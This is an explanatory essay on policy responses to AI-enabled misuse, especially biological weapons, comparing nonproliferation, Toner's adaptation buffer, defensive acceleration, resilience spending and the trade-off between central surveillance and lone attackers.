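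States may be better off with a very strong advantage for attackers than with a moderate one. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence is easy. A moderate advantage for attackers is worst, because peace then requires large armies and any war is large. With a very strong advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and small. This result wouldn't apply to a weapon that destroys cities, since making it easier to use would not make each attack smaller.

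The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that biology already favours attackers over defenders and that AI may increase their advantage. Better AI may not be enough for defenders to overcome this advantage in biological weapons. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains that even a very capable protein-prediction system may not easily find a cure for a poison that a weaker system designed.

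### Deterrence for states, locks for everyone else

If threats work on governments but not on all individuals, it makes sense to treat the two differently, as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. Between states, they rely on "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state that tries to dominate the world with AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project by hacking it or even bombing its data centres. For terrorists and other private attackers, they propose non-proliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of their hands.

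Deterrence can work between states because only a few can build the most advanced AI, and their data centres are large and hard to hide. Millions of private users offer no such targets, so Hendrycks and his co-authors would track advanced chips, protect the files that contain trained models, and build safeguards into AI systems so that they refuse to help with attacks.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that the danger is real but thinks that limiting who has dangerous AI will only work for a while. The most advanced systems are expensive to train, but the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly. Suppose an AI that could help a beginner make a plague costs $100 million to train, and the cost falls tenfold each year. After three years it would cost $100,000, and after five it would cost $1,000. At first a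 government could monitor the few companies able to train such a system, but eventually it would have to monitor anybody with a good computer.

Toner compares this with a world in which each discovery reduced the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective as inspectors went from checking enrichment plants to investigating anyone who owned a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

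Toner proposes that society prepare during the "adaptation buffer", the period between a company first developing a dangerous AI ability and everyone being able to get it. For biological threats, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, developing drugs that work against many viruses, and improving disease monitoring. She supports limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer, but not trying to keep the ability secret forever. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), arguing that controlling which systems people develop and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

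Toner doesn't promise this will work. The buffer could be too short, or several threats could arrive at once. She also limits the argument to misuse by people, because she is less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that act against humans on their own.

### Defensive acceleration and the weapon with no defence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has a related programme called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. It aims to speed up the development of technologies that protect people without giving a central authority more control over them, such as air filters, vaccines and secure software. They reduce the damage from an attack and, unlike surveillance systems, are hard for a tyrant to use against the people they protect.

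Nielsen notes, however, that neither Buterin nor Bostrom has solved the problem of who will pay for protection. If a company spends money on stopping plagues, everyone benefits, including people who pay nothing, so markets provide too little protection. One remedy he considers is a tax on dangerous technology, like a carbon tax, which would make companies bear more of the risk they create. The right rate would be hard to set because the worst harms haven't happened yet.

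Critics' more basic objection is that a single cheap weapon without a defence would defeat both adaptation and defensive acceleration. One example is mirror life, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image versions of ordinary molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognize. Suppose AI makes 20 new kinds of weapon possible, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of having a good enough defence. The chance that all 20 do is only 36 per cent. Also, once an AI that can design such weapons is released, nobody can recall the copies.

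On this view, governments must at least control the most capable AI until defences are in place everywhere. The critics doubt that controlling materials would be easier. They think that if preventing mirror life means monitoring every biology laboratory on Earth, governments might as well use the same powers to control the AI.

The objection about a single failure also applies to non-proliferation. A system of controls with a 95 per cent chance of holding each year has only a 36 per cent chance of holding for 20 years. Combining controls with defence gives better odds than either alone. If, on average, half of the 20 weapons eventually escaped control, the chance that at least one escaped with no defence against it would still be about 40 per cent, compared with 64 per cent with defence alone.

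By 2026 the argument had moved towards how much time controls could provide. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) states that publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the most advanced systems. If so, the buffer is too short for much of what Toner wants done in that time. A government can't build a vaccine factory in three months, so it would have to start building before the danger was clear.

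Kapoor and Narayanan favour spending on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They point to computer security, where automated tools have for years been far better than people at finding some kinds of flaws. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders used them to repair their systems. For biology, they would concentrate on the steps after getting information, such as buying materials, using specialized equipment and learning practical skills.

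They also worry that restrictions could keep expanding. A serious effort to keep AI from spreading would have to limit freely downloadable models, and perhaps require permission for each new release. Each later technology could justify similar restrictions. In the 1990s the American government restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it. It later relaxed those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

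The computer examples are less persuasive for weapons that kill millions. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the early internet went through a painful period when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Defenders learned from those attacks because the attacks were survivable. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that governments have done little to build resilience, which takes money and cooperation from many agencies, while an order restricting a few companies takes only one signature. Resilience may be the better policy, but it may come too late.

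### Tyrants and lone attackers

Many of these choices come down to whether people should fear a central authority more than they fear each other.

The first argument against the authority is that governments have murdered millions of their own citizens, and no lone attacker has come close. Rulers already abuse their power, while the weapon that would justify universal surveillance may never exist. Past tyrannies fell partly because people could plot in secret, so a ruler who could see and hear everything might never lose power. If that ruler governed the whole world, no free country would be left to flee to or copy. Armed citizens may once have restrained bad governments somewhat, but under this arrangement only the government would have the most destructive weapons.

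The case for the authority is that individuals can't be bargained with, voted out or overthrown in time. A government can divide its powers, and even a terrible one usually wants its people to stay alive. Tyranny, unlike extinction, also leaves survivors who may be able to recover. Bostrom adds that refusing to build a careful system now may not prevent a police state later, because frightened governments would probably rush to build a worse system after the first few cities were destroyed.

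The disagreement depends on how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. Suppose 180,000 people could each end civilization, and an authority could disarm them all but would have a 0.5 per cent chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the authority is safer when each person's yearly chance of attacking is above one in 36 million. Estimates based on suicide bombings and deliberate airline crashes range from about one in 140 million to one in 800,000, so the break-even point falls within that range. Someone who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as tyranny would prefer the authority at any rate above one in 360 million, which includes every rate in the range. But these estimates probably overstate how many people would want to kill everyone. The 0.5 per cent figure is also a guess, and the risk of tyranny might be much higher under an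 authority with total surveillance.

Government powers are easier to justify when they are limited to a particular danger. Bostrom suggests starting with measures such as tracking key biological materials, checking the backgrounds of people in certain laboratories, and requiring suppliers to verify their customers. A government that tracks orders for smallpox DNA doesn't need to monitor everyone's private conversations. This works as long as the weapon requires something rare. If a weapon needed only glass, metal and a battery, the police would have to watch everyone, and it would be much harder to avoid choosing between the danger of mass harm and the danger of mass surveillance.
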